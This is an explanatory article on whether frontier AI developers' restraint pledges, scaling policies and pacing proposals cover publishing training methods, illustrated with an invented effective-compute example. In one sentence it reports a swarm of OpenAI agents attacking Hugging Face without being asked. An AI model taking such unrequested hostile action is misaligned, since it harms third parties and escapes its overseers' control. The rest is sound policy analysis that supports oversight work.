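# Frontier AI restraint commitments and the publication of research methods

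## Releasing a model and publishing a method

Frontier AI developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. A restraint commitment is a developer's stated promise or policy to limit, for safety reasons, what it trains, uses, releases or publishes. Some developers have promised not to train past a certain level of capability until safeguards are ready, not to offer a dangerous model to customers, or not to speed up the field.

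Most restraint commitments concern models. A model is a particular trained system, in practice a very large file of numbers (the weights) that a company can keep on its own servers. A method is knowledge about how to make a model, such as an algorithm, a training recipe or a technique for choosing data. If a company keeps the weights private but describes the recipe in a conference paper, a rival with enough computers can train a model that is as good or better. So a developer might keep every promise about its models and still advance the field.

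### Four acts a promise can limit

Training is the computation that produces a model, and some rules already apply during it. California's SB 53, a 2025 law reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers developers once they begin training a model using more than 1e26 operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros).

Internal use comes next, often long before any customer sees the model. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, define it as making a system available only within the organisation that developed it. Internal use differs from development because the system is already doing useful work. Staff may run versions without the usual refusals, and the system may have permission to edit experimental code or launch training runs. Kwon and Casper argue that internal use shapes everything the public later gets, because companies use their best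 models to help build the next ones.

Releasing a model means giving outsiders access to it through a product, an API or downloadable weights. SB 53 defines "deploy" in nearly the same way, as making a model available to a third party, but it does not count giving the model to an outside tester.

Publishing a method means making public how a developer obtained a capability, in enough detail to help others reproduce it. A recent example is Muon, an optimizer, which is the rule that adjusts a model's weights during training. It competes with AdamW, the standard choice for nearly a decade. Other developers adopted Muon after it was openly published. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists Zhipu AI's GLM-4.5 and GLM-5 and DeepSeek's V4 among the models trained with it.

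Developers sometimes release a model without publishing its method. OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before the public did, according to *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025), and when it released the model, it withheld the method. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) contrasts the 2019 GPT-2 paper, which gave details of architecture, data and algorithms, with the 2023 GPT-4 report, which gave almost none.

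Releasing a model as downloadable weights also reveals some of the method used to make it. Anyone who has the weights can read off the architecture, and developers of such models often describe their training too. Buck points out in *How useful is the information you get*, on the blog of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, that these developers still tend to keep some things secret, such as the mix of training data.

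### The public and the private frontier

The frontier is the highest level of general AI capability reached so far. The public frontier is the highest level reached by any released model, and the private frontier is the highest level reached by any model, released or not.

A company's internal models can be far ahead of those it has released. *The Hidden AI Frontier* (AI Frontiers, 2025) recounts that when OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it already had another model that had performed at gold-medal level on the most prestigious mathematics competition and that it did not plan to release for months. In November 2026, OpenAI published a curve of internal test scores for its models from GPT-3.5 onward. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Zvi read the curve as showing a large improvement from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2 and a further gap between GPT-6.2 and the company's next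 internal model.

A company has a reason to hold back a model that speeds up research, because the model is worth more to it if competitors cannot use it. But a company that holds back loses customers to whoever releases first, and Buck thinks this has lately pushed companies to release models soon after they finish training and testing them. He expects delays to grow again if one company gets far enough ahead to stop worrying about competitors.

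What a promise "not to push the frontier" rules out depends on whether it covers the private frontier, the public one, or both. A company that trains a record-breaking model and keeps it in-house moves only the private frontier. A published method can move both, through the models that other companies train with it.

### Effective compute

To say how far a method moves the frontier, one needs a scale on which better methods and bigger computers both count. Researchers mostly use effective compute. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives the usual definition:

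effective compute = efficiency gain × training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations in the training run. The efficiency gain is the number of operations the older method would need to produce an equally capable model, divided by the number the new method needs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) defines the gain as f(C), where the new method needs C/f(C) operations to match the performance the old method reaches with C operations. The gain is written as a function of C because it can differ with the size of the run.

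Better methods have contributed a large share of past growth in effective compute. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimates that effective compute grew about 22-billion-fold between 2014 and 2023. It attributes a factor of roughly a million to physical computing and about 22,000 to better methods, though it calls the 22,000 figure a "naive" extrapolation.

### An invented example with three developers

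The companies and numbers in this example are made up. Developer A trains its models with 1e26 operations. Its richer rival B uses 2e26, and a small laboratory, C, has 4e25. A finds a method that triples efficiency. The table gives each developer's effective compute.

| | Before the method | A uses it privately | A publishes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (1e26 operations) | 1e26 | 3e26 | 3e26 |
| B (2e26 operations) | 2e26 | 2e26 | 6e26 |
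| C (4e25 operations) | 4e25 | 4e25 | 1.2e26 |
| Highest of the three | 2e26 | 3e26 | 6e26 |

As long as A doesn't publish its method, the private frontier is A's unreleased model at 3e26. Once A publishes, B can train at 6e26, which doubles the frontier even though A hasn't released a model.

Suppose A had instead released its model and kept the method secret. If B's earlier model was already on the market, the public frontier would have risen from 2e26 to 3e26. Publishing the method raises it to 6e26 as soon as B trains and releases a new model. In this example, then, a promise that covers release but not publication restrains only the smaller of the two effects. A also loses its lead by publishing, going from 1.5 times B's level to half of it.

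C is still five times behind the leader, as it was at the start, but it has passed the level A had reached before the discovery. Pilz and colleagues distinguish two effects: a given budget now buys a more capable model (the performance effect), and a given capability now costs less, so more developers can reach it (the access effect). They took both terms from *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (2020), which applied them to training data. If some dangerous ability appears at an effective compute of 5e26, B gets there first. If it appears at 1e26, publication puts it within C's reach. C's run would still be under SB 53's threshold of 1e26, because the law counts operations without adjusting for how efficiently the method uses them.

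### What the example assumes

The numbers are correct only if B did not already have the method, can use it immediately, and gains as much from it as A does, and any of these assumptions may be false.

B may have known the method before A published it. The standard example is the Chinchilla scaling laws, a rule for dividing a training budget between model size and data. According to Buck, people at OpenAI and Anthropic knew them before DeepMind published them. If B had already known A's method, B would already have been at 6e26 and the paper would have helped only C. A cannot easily find out whether B knows the method. Buck has heard that OpenAI wrongly assumed other companies knew the technique behind its o1 model, which uses reinforcement learning to train models to reason step by step.

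B may also get the method without a paper. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* describes a cycle in which one laboratory jumps ahead with a new model and the others then work out the key advances and copy them. Pilz and colleagues add that a laboratory can also get a method through leaks, independent discovery or employees who change companies. Where this happens, publication only gives B the method some months sooner.

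The number of months is hard to estimate, but the method itself can be given a rough value. Epoch AI's best guess is that the compute needed for a given capability falls about tenfold a year, with an 80% range from twofold to fiftyfold. At tenfold, a threefold gain equals a little under six months of the field's ordinary progress. At twofold it equals about nineteen months, and at fiftyfold between three and four. For developers in C's position, MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) finds that the compute needed to match an existing capability fell 16- to 60-fold a year between 2023 and 2025. At those rates, C would soon have reached A's old level anyway. But these averages include whatever other developers learned from published methods, so they cannot show that publication makes little difference.

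Some methods are easier to use "at once" than others. Muon was easy to adopt because a scaling factor, described in *Muon* (2025), makes its steps the same size as AdamW's, so a developer can keep most of its existing settings. A technique that required a year of collecting new data would reach B's models much later, and even an easy change usually has to wait for the next big training run.

The assumption of equal gains is the weakest. Measurements of the same method can differ widely. *Muon* reports that the optimizer reaches a given loss (prediction error) with 48–52% of AdamW's operations, about a twofold gain. *Practical Efficiency of Muon for Pretraining* (2025) finds a saving of only 10–15% in training text, which at a fixed model size is less than a 1.2-fold gain. B may also already use techniques that overlap with A's, which would reduce its gain. Gundlach and colleagues measured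 a 7.9-fold total gain from a combined set of improvements, whereas multiplying the separate gains had predicted 21.7-fold.

Gains can also depend on scale. Gundlach and colleagues compared the Transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, with the older LSTM and found that the Transformer's advantage grew with the size of the run. Epoch AI reads their chart as a gain of 6.3 at 1e15 operations and 26 at 3e16. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) reports small-scale tests in which techniques of this type hurt performance at first and matched the baseline only as the models grew. If A's method behaved this way, with a gain of two for C, three for A and four for B, publication would put C at 8e25 and B at 8e26. Compared with the table, the frontier would rise further and access would widen less.

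How much weight this deserves is uncertain. The experiments by Gundlach and colleagues stopped at about 1e18 operations, eight orders of magnitude below A's run, and the choice of optimizer gave roughly the same gain at every scale they tested. The equal-gains assumption may therefore be tolerable for an optimizer like Muon, though probably not for a new architecture.

### What else a developer can publish

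Companies publish much besides methods. A safety report describes what a model can do, what could go wrong and what the company has done about it. The transparency reports that SB 53 requires include intended uses and, from large developers, summaries of risk assessments. A reader would not learn how to train the model from either kind of report.

Competitors can learn from a benchmark score how far a company has got, but not how it got there. OpenAI's scores of November 2026 test this distinction well because laboratories usually guard such numbers as trade secrets, as Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* notes. The scores are log-perplexities, which measure how badly a model predicts the next piece of text, so lower is better. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce new results in mathematics.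 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, conceded that the numbers give competitors a clearer picture of where the company stands. They have some value to a rival, who learns that 0.76 is possible and perhaps worth spending on, but who still has to work out how to reach it.

Outputs are a harder case because they can pass on a capability without explaining it. In distillation, a developer trains a new model on the answers of an existing one. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, an early example that kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities for 3% of the teacher's training compute. Outputs from A's model could therefore help C a lot. They would help B less, because distillation mostly brings a model closer to its teacher's level, whereas a method makes whatever compute its new user has more effective. A can also limit or cut off access to its model, but it cannot withdraw a method that others have read.

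### Promises about pace and promises about hazard

Restraint commitments have two different purposes, and whether a commitment has anything to do with methods depends largely on which purpose it serves.

A commitment about pace is meant to avoid speeding up AI progress in general. For example, Anthropic says in *Core views on AI safety* (2023) that it generally does not publish its capabilities research (work that makes AI systems generally better or more efficient) because it does not want to speed up progress. A commitment about hazard is meant to prevent harm from a particular model with dangerous abilities. The same document announces a commitment of this kind, a plan to develop models beyond a certain capability threshold only if safety standards can be met.

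In the invented example, A's paper bears directly on a commitment about pace, because such a commitment is meant to avoid accelerations like B's jump to 6e26. A commitment about hazard would require A to test its own model at 3e26 and hold it back if the tests went badly. Those tests would not cover the paper, which contains no model, or the model at 6e26, which belongs to B.

Some proposals combine a commitment about pace with one about hazard. In the essay that accompanied OpenAI's scores, Pachocki asks developers to agree on a level of perplexity that none of them will go beyond until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour reaches a concrete milestone. This limits the pace of general capability, but the condition for lifting the limit is a safeguard against hazard. A company could stay within such a limit and still publish a method that helps every other developer reach it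 sooner.

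## What pledges not to push the frontier promise

When people say that an AI developer promised not to push the frontier, they usually mean Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff founded in 2021 and which makes the Claude models. People disagree about what it promised, partly because the evidence is a mix of recollections of private conversations, a text the company published in March 2023, and its conduct when it released its models. The promise people remember is about launching models, while the published text is mostly about publishing research and describes a habit more than a promise. Under either one, Anthropic could still train the most capable model in the world.

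### The promise that people remember

Dustin Moskovitz, a Facebook co-founder and early investor in Anthropic, talked to the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and came away with the impression that Anthropic had committed "to not meaningfully advance the frontier with a launch".

Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, gave a fuller account of a conversation with Amodei in late October 2022. As Gwern recalls it, Anthropic would invest heavily in scaling and train models at or beyond the frontier for safety research. It would give outsiders access only to its second-best models, and would wait for somebody else to release a better one before catching up. This would keep Anthropic relevant without feeding a race.

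Both accounts are recollections of private conversations, and they agree on the main point. They are not fully independent, because Gwern wrote only after Moskovitz had spoken and knew by then that others had the same impression. A critic of the company has since reported that Nishad Singh, a former executive of the crypto exchange FTX and another early investor, also had that impression.

One Anthropic employee, who joined in 2023 and had tried beforehand to understand the company's strategy, never took it to rule out advancing the state of the art. The employee understood that the company meant to think carefully about when to release models and to advance capabilities for the sake of safety research, and saw these as general thoughts about strategy. A critic replied that another staff member had said the idea of not pushing the frontier was widespread in 2022, but the first employee disputed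 that description.

Nearly all of these memories can be accurate, because when an executive describes an intention, one listener may hear a plan and another a promise. They make it likely that Anthropic's leadership talked in 2022 about not leading the field with its launches, but they can't show that the leadership considered this a binding commitment.

The pledges don't cover research methods. Moskovitz's phrase ends "with a launch", and Gwern's account is about who gets access to which model. Anthropic could have published every training recipe it had without breaking the remembered promise.

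### The sentence of March 2023

In *Core views*, Anthropic sorts its research into three areas. "Capabilities" covers general improvements to AI systems, including better reinforcement learning algorithms. "Alignment capabilities" covers developing new training algorithms that make systems more helpful, honest and harmless. "Alignment science" studies whether systems really are aligned and how well those algorithms work. The company writes "We generally don't publish this kind of work" only about capabilities, and gives the pace of progress as its reason.

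The reason fits the company's account of AI progress, which names three main ingredients: training data, computation and improved algorithms. A footnote in the document adds that algorithmic progress appears to be exponential and faster than Moore's Law, the long-run doubling of chip density about every two years. A company that publishes an improved algorithm therefore gives its competitors one of the three ingredients.

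As a promise, though, the sentence is weak. "Generally" allows exceptions, and Anthropic doesn't say what would justify one or who would decide. Earlier in the same document, the company plans "externally legible commitments" on its safety threshold for developing models and on letting an outside organisation evaluate them, but it does not use the word "commitments" for publication. The text was still on Anthropic's website in the second half of 2026, so the company has not withdrawn the sentence, but the post describes its habits in 2023 and is weak evidence of what it does now.

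Even years of withholding training methods are weak evidence that a company does so to avoid speeding up AI progress, because a company unconcerned about the pace would also keep its best methods from competitors. Delaying a launch is better evidence of restraint because the company loses sales.

The boundary between the areas also matters, because Anthropic withholds only work that falls on one side of it. The company classes reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and Constitutional AI as alignment capabilities. RLHF trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, and Constitutional AI replaces much of that feedback with a model's own judgements, guided by a written list of principles. Anthropic grants that such techniques are often economically valuable, and it defends RLHF against doubts that it is real safety research. But in the same document it cites Constitutional AI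 as an early sign that AI is speeding up AI research, because the technique reduces the need for human feedback. So a technique can fall outside the area that Anthropic withholds and still add to the acceleration that the withholding is meant to avoid. The company also wants some training methods to spread. If safety turns out to be hard but solvable, it expects its main contribution will be to "find and propagate" safe ways to train powerful systems.

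In the same passage, Anthropic also says it aims to be "thoughtful about demonstrations of frontier capabilities (even without publication)". It trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and chose to use it for safety research instead of releasing it. It began to deploy Claude once the gap between the model and the public state of the art had narrowed. This is the closest written support for what Moskovitz and Gwern remember, since Anthropic was judging a launch by its distance from the public frontier. But it describes one past decision, and Anthropic did not say it would decide the next one the same way.

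### The launch of Claude 3

For about a year, Anthropic's releases were consistent with the promise people remembered. Gwern noted that Claude 1 and Claude 2 were weaker than GPT-4, although Claude 2 could for a long time handle longer texts than any other decent model. Anthropic's reputation for restraint had also spread outside the company. Gwern cited a paper co-written by Helen Toner, then a member of OpenAI's board, which mentioned in passing that Anthropic did not push the frontier the way OpenAI did.

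In March 2024 Anthropic released the Claude 3 family and announced that the largest model, Opus, outperformed its peers on most of the common benchmarks. It described Opus as "leading the frontier of general intelligence". People who had heard of a promise by Anthropic not to push the frontier objected at once.

Part of the dispute was over whether Opus had "meaningfully" advanced the frontier. Some readers thought it had not, or only slightly, but one critic came to think over the following weeks that it had. People also disagreed about whether the company's announcement counted as evidence. A defender of the company was inclined to discount it, because marketing staff often write things that the leadership and technical staff would not. The critic answered that if a company's public statements about its own product don't count, outsiders can't hold it to anything.

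The critic is right about this, I'd say, would be one natural reaction, and the reason lies in the word "meaningfully".

 The word needs a measure, and the only one that outsiders had was the company's own table of benchmark results.

Another defence was that Claude 3 might have slowed the leader in the race. If OpenAI alone had the best model, investors could expect it to charge high prices in a very large market. With several companies at the same level, they would expect lower profits and would have to split their money. This argument is speculative, and nobody tested it against investment figures. It also bears more on the purpose of the remembered promise, which in Gwern's account was to avoid contributing to a race, than on its wording, since Moskovitz's phrase is about the launch whatever its effects.

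### Launching, training and spreading knowledge

"Advancing the frontier" can mean launching a model better than any on the market, training a model better than any in existence, or spreading knowledge that lets others build better ones. The table applies each meaning to the same events, as if Anthropic had promised not to advance the frontier in that sense.

| Event | By launching | By training | By spreading knowledge |
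|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic trains Claude in spring 2022 and holds it back | Kept | Possibly broken | Kept |
| It releases Claude 1 and 2 in 2023 | Kept, except perhaps for Claude 2's long inputs | No sign of a breach | Kept |
| It releases Claude 3 Opus in March 2024 | Broken, by its own description of the model | Possibly broken | Largely kept |
| It publishes Constitutional AI | Not affected | Not affected | Broken, if the work speeds up capabilities |

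If the promise was not to train models beyond the frontier, Anthropic may have broken it from the start. Its remark about a narrowing gap implies that the Claude of 2022 was ahead of the models then on the market. Claude may not have been ahead of every model in existence, since OpenAI was using GPT-4 internally about six months before releasing it in March 2023. A company can't easily tell whether it is advancing the private frontier, because it can't see its competitors' unreleased models. The training reading also doesn't match the evidence. Gwern's account expressly allows training beyond the frontier, and in *Core views* Anthropic argues that safety research needs large models. The early statement of the company's aims that critics quote is only against building models "way bigger" than those of other organisations, which leaves plenty of room to build slightly better ones.

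Interpreting the pledge as a limit on launching models fits the recollections best, but this interpretation is also the hardest to reconcile with the launch of Claude 3. Launching a model spreads some knowledge through its scores and outputs, but doesn't reveal how it was made.

The written sentence supports the knowledge reading, but the recollections add almost nothing to it. Together, the sentence and the recollections describe a coherent policy: train at the frontier, release the second-best model, and keep the methods private. Such a policy would let the private frontier advance while holding back launches and published methods. No single source shows Anthropic promising all of this. The evidence for the part about launches is people's memory, and the written sentence about methods is qualified by "generally".

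### Was anyone entitled to rely on it?

Anthropic's defenders say it never made a public commitment about the frontier, so Claude 3 could not break one. Its published commitments are in its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023, which makes further scaling conditional on safety measures but does not require the company to stay behind its competitors. The employee who joined in 2023 says an explicit strategy replaced a loose one. Some outsiders add that no company with hundreds of staff and billions of dollars in investment would keep a promise never to advance its own field, and that listeners should have known this.

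According to one reconstruction from public information, the intention changed in late 2022 or early 2023, perhaps because ChatGPT had set off a commercial race. If so, Gwern spoke to Amodei just before or during the change, and the employee learned about the strategy afterward, so both could be right about what they heard.

The reply to this defence is that people acted on what they were told. Moskovitz was an investor, and critics say that prospective employees heard the same thing. A company that learns its backers believe in a promise it never made can correct them. Critics complained that Anthropic still had not done so when it released its next model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in the summer of 2024. They asked only that Anthropic either say the policy had changed or explain how its releases were consistent with it.

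The defence works against the charge of breaking a published commitment. It does not address the complaint that people relied on a private assurance, which can mislead them whether or not anyone writes it down. Anthropic's statement about publishing research, by contrast, is public, but it commits the company to so little that Anthropic could publish a capabilities paper and call it an exception.

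### The pacing essay of September 2026

By 2026 Anthropic was openly training and selling frontier models, and its leadership had turned to limiting the speed of progress. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that companies must improve their models' capabilities more slowly. One reason he gave was that AI had begun to speed up AI development across the industry, a process known as recursive self-improvement. The other was that in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, without being asked to.

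Amodei's plan has three steps. First, companies accept embedded outside evaluators, which Anthropic has committed to doing unilaterally. Second, companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked AI progress", with government help where the law makes such agreements difficult. Third, democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. He says explicitly that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Companies would take enough time to align and safeguard their models, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had.

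None of the three steps, as he describes them, is about publishing methods. The second comes closest, because published methods speed up progress. But a limit on how fast each company's own models improve would not restrict what the company publishes.

Amodei worries about capabilities spreading by other routes. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he wants restrictions on the sale of advanced chips to China, stronger protection against model theft, and measures against unauthorised distillation. A published paper, like theft or distillation, lets another developer gain a capability without doing the original work, and it is available in China the day it comes out.

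In the essay he writes that slowing AI made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about alignment. This is hard to reconcile with what Anthropic wrote in March 2023, when it gave the pace of progress as its reason for not publishing capabilities research and said it might prefer progress to slow enough to make the transition manageable. The two positions are compatible if one distinguishes between declining to speed up progress and actively slowing it, since a company can reasonably decline to speed up progress even when it sees no use for a pause.

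### What other developers have pledged

Amodei's essay drew public support from competitors. The Indian Express' *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race* quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as agreeing on the need "to pace the frontier" and promising to admit independent evaluators as well. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the direction correct and said the details needed working through, but he did not promise anything specific. Neither statement mentions research methods.

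Other measures of that period concerned training. The same article reports that OpenAI had paused training on GPT-6 Astra for a little over two weeks before releasing it to a limited group. Anthropic had announced its own temporary changes of pace shortly before the essay. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that these were a good first step but that the field needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of the "ad hoc decisions to slow down" it had seen so far. The best-known earlier proposal was a 2023 open letter that asked all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Neither Amodei nor Altman signed it. The perplexity ceiling that OpenAI's chief scientist proposed in November 2026 would also limit training.

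Anthropic's 2023 sentence is weak, but unlike these later pledges and proposals, it cites the publication of methods as a cause of faster progress.

### The second essay and its measures

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November 2026, Amodei (2026) turned the general idea into specific measures. He begins with the theory behind Anthropic, a "Race to the Top" in which the company adopts good safety practices and competition for staff and customers pushes other companies to match them. Publishing is part of this theory because other companies can adopt safety innovations "once published". He is referring there to publishing safety techniques, in line with the division of 2023.

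He also concedes that although the Race to the Top works better for the company in the lead, "being ahead also accelerates the field". He adds in a footnote that it still works to some extent for a company that is not leading. This means the strategy Gwern remembers, of releasing only second-best models, would still give Anthropic some influence over its competitors. The blogger thezvi makes a similar point about acceleration in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. He doubts the trade-off is worthwhile, because he thinks Anthropic's example draws others into a race to superintelligence as well as a race to the top.

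Amodei then lists five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on recursive self-improvement, and pacing the frontier. None of them is about publication. The table shows which act each main measure limits. It omits the evaluators because they check compliance.

| Measure | Applies to | Act it limits |
|---|---|---|
| Delay of the next model's pretraining by at least six weeks | Anthropic | Training |
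| 14-day wait before a new frontier model does capabilities research | Anthropic | Internal use |
| Hold on the general release of some newer models | Anthropic | Model release |
| Risk assessment before training or internal deployment | All frontier developers, if enacted | Training and internal use |
| Waiting period of 60 to 90 days | All frontier developers, if enacted | Internal use |
| Capability thresholds that require matching safety measures | All frontier developers, if enacted | Training and model release |

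WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that Anthropic moved pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January for its next model to improve security and alignment. Amodei said that no particular incident had prompted the decision and that the company would extend the delay if it was not satisfied by January. He called a six-week delay substantial, since American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

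Tech Trenches' sceptical blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that Anthropic had already disclosed the delay, of "more than a month", in its share prospectus of 26 October. The company also kept releasing models, with Claude Opus 5.5 in September and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 in November. According to the post, Anthropic had given up more earlier in the year, when it held Mythos back from February to June. Outsiders may also be unable to confirm the dates of the delay.

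WPXI also reports an estimate by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Even if all progress stopped during the six-week delay, the other 46 weeks of the year at double speed would bring as much progress as 92 weeks at the old speed. Researchers can also keep improving their methods during the delay and use them in January.

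Anthropic has pledged to wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research meant to make future models more capable. Amodei calls this an experiment. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds it hopelessly inadequate. He supposes that six more generations of Claude remain before a loss of control, in which case the waits would total 84 days. He thinks a company that believes it may destroy the world should stop, whatever its competitors do.

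The 84 days is an upper bound, whether or not one accepts Häggström's forecast. He assumes no other progress during the wait, but the rule applies only to the new model, so Anthropic's staff and older models can continue capabilities research. Amodei's own aim in September was to gain an extra year or two before models reach critical capability, far longer than 84 days.

Alignment, security and safety work are exempt from the wait. Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic itself decides which work is exempt and which is forbidden. The company drew much the same line in 2023 to decide what it would publish. If Anthropic classes a new training technique like Constitutional AI as safety work, it can use a new model to help develop the technique from the first day and publish it afterwards, even if the technique also greatly improves capabilities.

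Amodei wants Congress to impose a similar but longer waiting period on every frontier developer. It would start at perhaps 60 to 90 days, and a qualified agency could extend it. In the passage that Häggström quotes, Amodei describes recursive self-improvement as a spectrum. It runs from using models to write code for filtering data, which companies have done for years, to a model building its successor with no human involvement, which he thinks AI cannot yet do and no company should attempt. He intends the waiting period to draw a line between the two. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that he compares it to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, giving people time to study a new model before it helps to build the next.

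Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) lists proposals for risk assessments before a company trains or internally deploys an advanced model, and for safety tests after which the government could block a model. It also lists thresholds that would stop companies from training or deploying models above a given capability until safety and security had improved to match. These three proposals apply to models, so a paper about how to train one would not trigger them.

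### How a paper compares with a delay

Suppose Anthropic finished training a new frontier model and published the method behind it on the same day. Anthropic's rule would keep the model away from capabilities research for two weeks, but a competitor could start applying the method the next morning, using the models it already had. Anthropic has strong commercial reasons not to publish the method so soon, but the rule doesn't forbid it.

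Effective compute gives a rough way to compare delays with published methods. Epoch AI's best guess is that methods become ten times as efficient each year. At that rate, 14 days of ordinary progress multiplies effective compute by about 1.09, six weeks by about 1.3, and the proposed 60 to 90 days by 1.5 to 1.8. Published measurements of the Muon optimizer's gain range from just under 1.2-fold to about twofold, or roughly four to sixteen weeks of progress. So one successful optimizer paper could give other developers about as much as a six-week delay takes from Anthropic, and possibly more.

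The comparison is rough because Epoch AI's range puts six weeks of progress anywhere between 1.08-fold and 1.6-fold, and AI assistance may have raised the rate since. A paper also doesn't help a developer who already knew the method. But a paper can speed up all of a company's competitors at once, whereas the delay slows only that company.

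## What scaling policies, joint commitments and laws say about methods

The 14-day wait and the six-week delay added to an older kind of promise, the scaling policy. Since 2023 the large developers have published these policies (some call them frontier safety frameworks), which tie the training or deployment of more capable models to stated safeguards. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research group GovAI, these documents became a foundation for regulation in California, New York and the European Union. If the companies left something out, lawmakers who borrowed from their policies may have left it out too.

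Anthropic's policy of July 2026 and OpenAI's framework of April 2025 contain no rule about publishing a training method. Both have security rules against theft, and both let the company decide whether to publish details or withhold them from its public safety reports.

### The texts side by side

Anthropic (2023) issued the first scaling policy of the three big companies. Version 3.4, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), revises it heavily. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is the second version. Google DeepMind has a Frontier Safety Framework, Meta has a Frontier AI Framework, and xAI has a Risk Management Framework.

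Companies have also made joint promises, at the White House in July 2023 and at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. The binding texts are the EU's AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. Companies can sign a code of practice to show that they comply with the EU's rules for general-purpose models.

| Text | What triggers a duty | Acts it mainly limits | Secrecy, disclosure or publication |
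|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 1.0, September 2023 | A model nears the next "AI safety level" | Training, internal use, release | Need-to-know access to training techniques inside the company |
| Anthropic, version 3.4, July 2026 | Capability thresholds, and for delays the position of competitors | Training, internal use, release | Company may redact training methods from risk reports; no rule on publishing them |
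| OpenAI, version 2, April 2025 | "High" or "Critical" capability in three areas | Release at High, development at Critical | Company may redact disclosures to protect intellectual property; no rule on publishing methods |
| Google DeepMind, version 3, September 2025 | "Critical capability levels" | Release, some large-scale internal use | Security levels against theft of weights |
| Meta, February 2025 | "High" or "critical" risk | Release at high, development at critical | Restricted access and protection against theft of the model |
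| xAI, August 2025 | Scores on tests of dangerous behaviour | Release | Security against theft |
| White House commitments, July 2023 | Models beyond the frontier of the time | Release | Protection of unreleased weights |
| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | Risk thresholds that each company sets | Training, release | Protection of unreleased weights; transparency with an exception for sensitive commercial information |
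| EU AI Act, 2024, and code of practice, 2025 | Offering a general-purpose model in the EU; presumed systemic risk above 1e25 operations | Release | Regulator can demand a description of training methods, in confidence |
| California SB 53, September 2025 | Training above 1e26 operations; more duties for developers with revenue over $500 million | None outright; it requires reports on release and internal use | Developer may redact trade secrets |
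| New York RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | Being a large developer of frontier models | Chiefly reporting duties | Developer may redact trade secrets |

The White House Accord of September 2026 is a newer joint commitment, signed by Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. It is voluntary and covers oversight of the companies through internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee.

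The company documents resemble each other partly because the companies draw on each other's work. OpenAI notes that its reports on capabilities and safeguards parallel Anthropic's, and that it drew on Meta's framework in setting its criteria for which dangers to track.

### How Anthropic's reason for secrecy changed

Anthropic's 2023 policy sorted models into AI safety levels (ASLs), based on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous organisms. Claude 2 was classed as ASL-2 at the time. ASL-3 was for models that would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse or show early signs of being able to copy themselves and operate alone. Anthropic committed to pause scaling, or delay deployment, whenever it could scale faster than it could meet the next level's safety requirements.

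A footnote defines "scaling" as broadly increasing the capabilities of AI systems, through more computation or "through algorithmic improvements". A better method therefore counted as scaling, provided Anthropic used it in its own models. The testing schedule also counted such methods. Anthropic would test a model after every fourfold increase in effective compute and at least every three months. It aimed to trigger a warning early enough to leave a sixfold margin before the dangerous level.

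Suppose an invented developer, A, finds a method that triples its effective compute. Under a rule like this, the method alone would not trigger a test before the three months were up. Two such methods would together give a ninefold gain, which is more than the whole safety margin if nobody tests in between. The rule is a sensible way to keep track of A's own models. But if A published the method, B's effective compute would also triple, and nothing in A's policy would require anyone to test B's model.

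The 2023 policy contains one passage that could be read as a restriction on publishing. Anthropic promised to take certain measures before training an ASL-3 model, including limiting access to training techniques and hyperparameters (the settings of a training run) to those who need to know. The stated purpose was "to avoid proliferation of dangerous AI models and the empowerment of bad actors".

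Taken literally, this is hard to reconcile with publishing the techniques behind such a model. It would be odd for a company to withhold techniques from most of its own staff to keep them from spreading, and then publish them. An argument that Anthropic had already promised not to publish its most important methods could start from this.

The argument has weaknesses, though. Anthropic put the passage under "containment measures", next to the rules on protecting weights and code from theft. Need-to-know systems usually let the owner reclassify information, and the policy doesn't specify who could do so or on what grounds. The clause also applies only from ASL-3, so it would not have covered a method Anthropic found while its models were at ASL-2, even if competitors could use that method to build something more dangerous.

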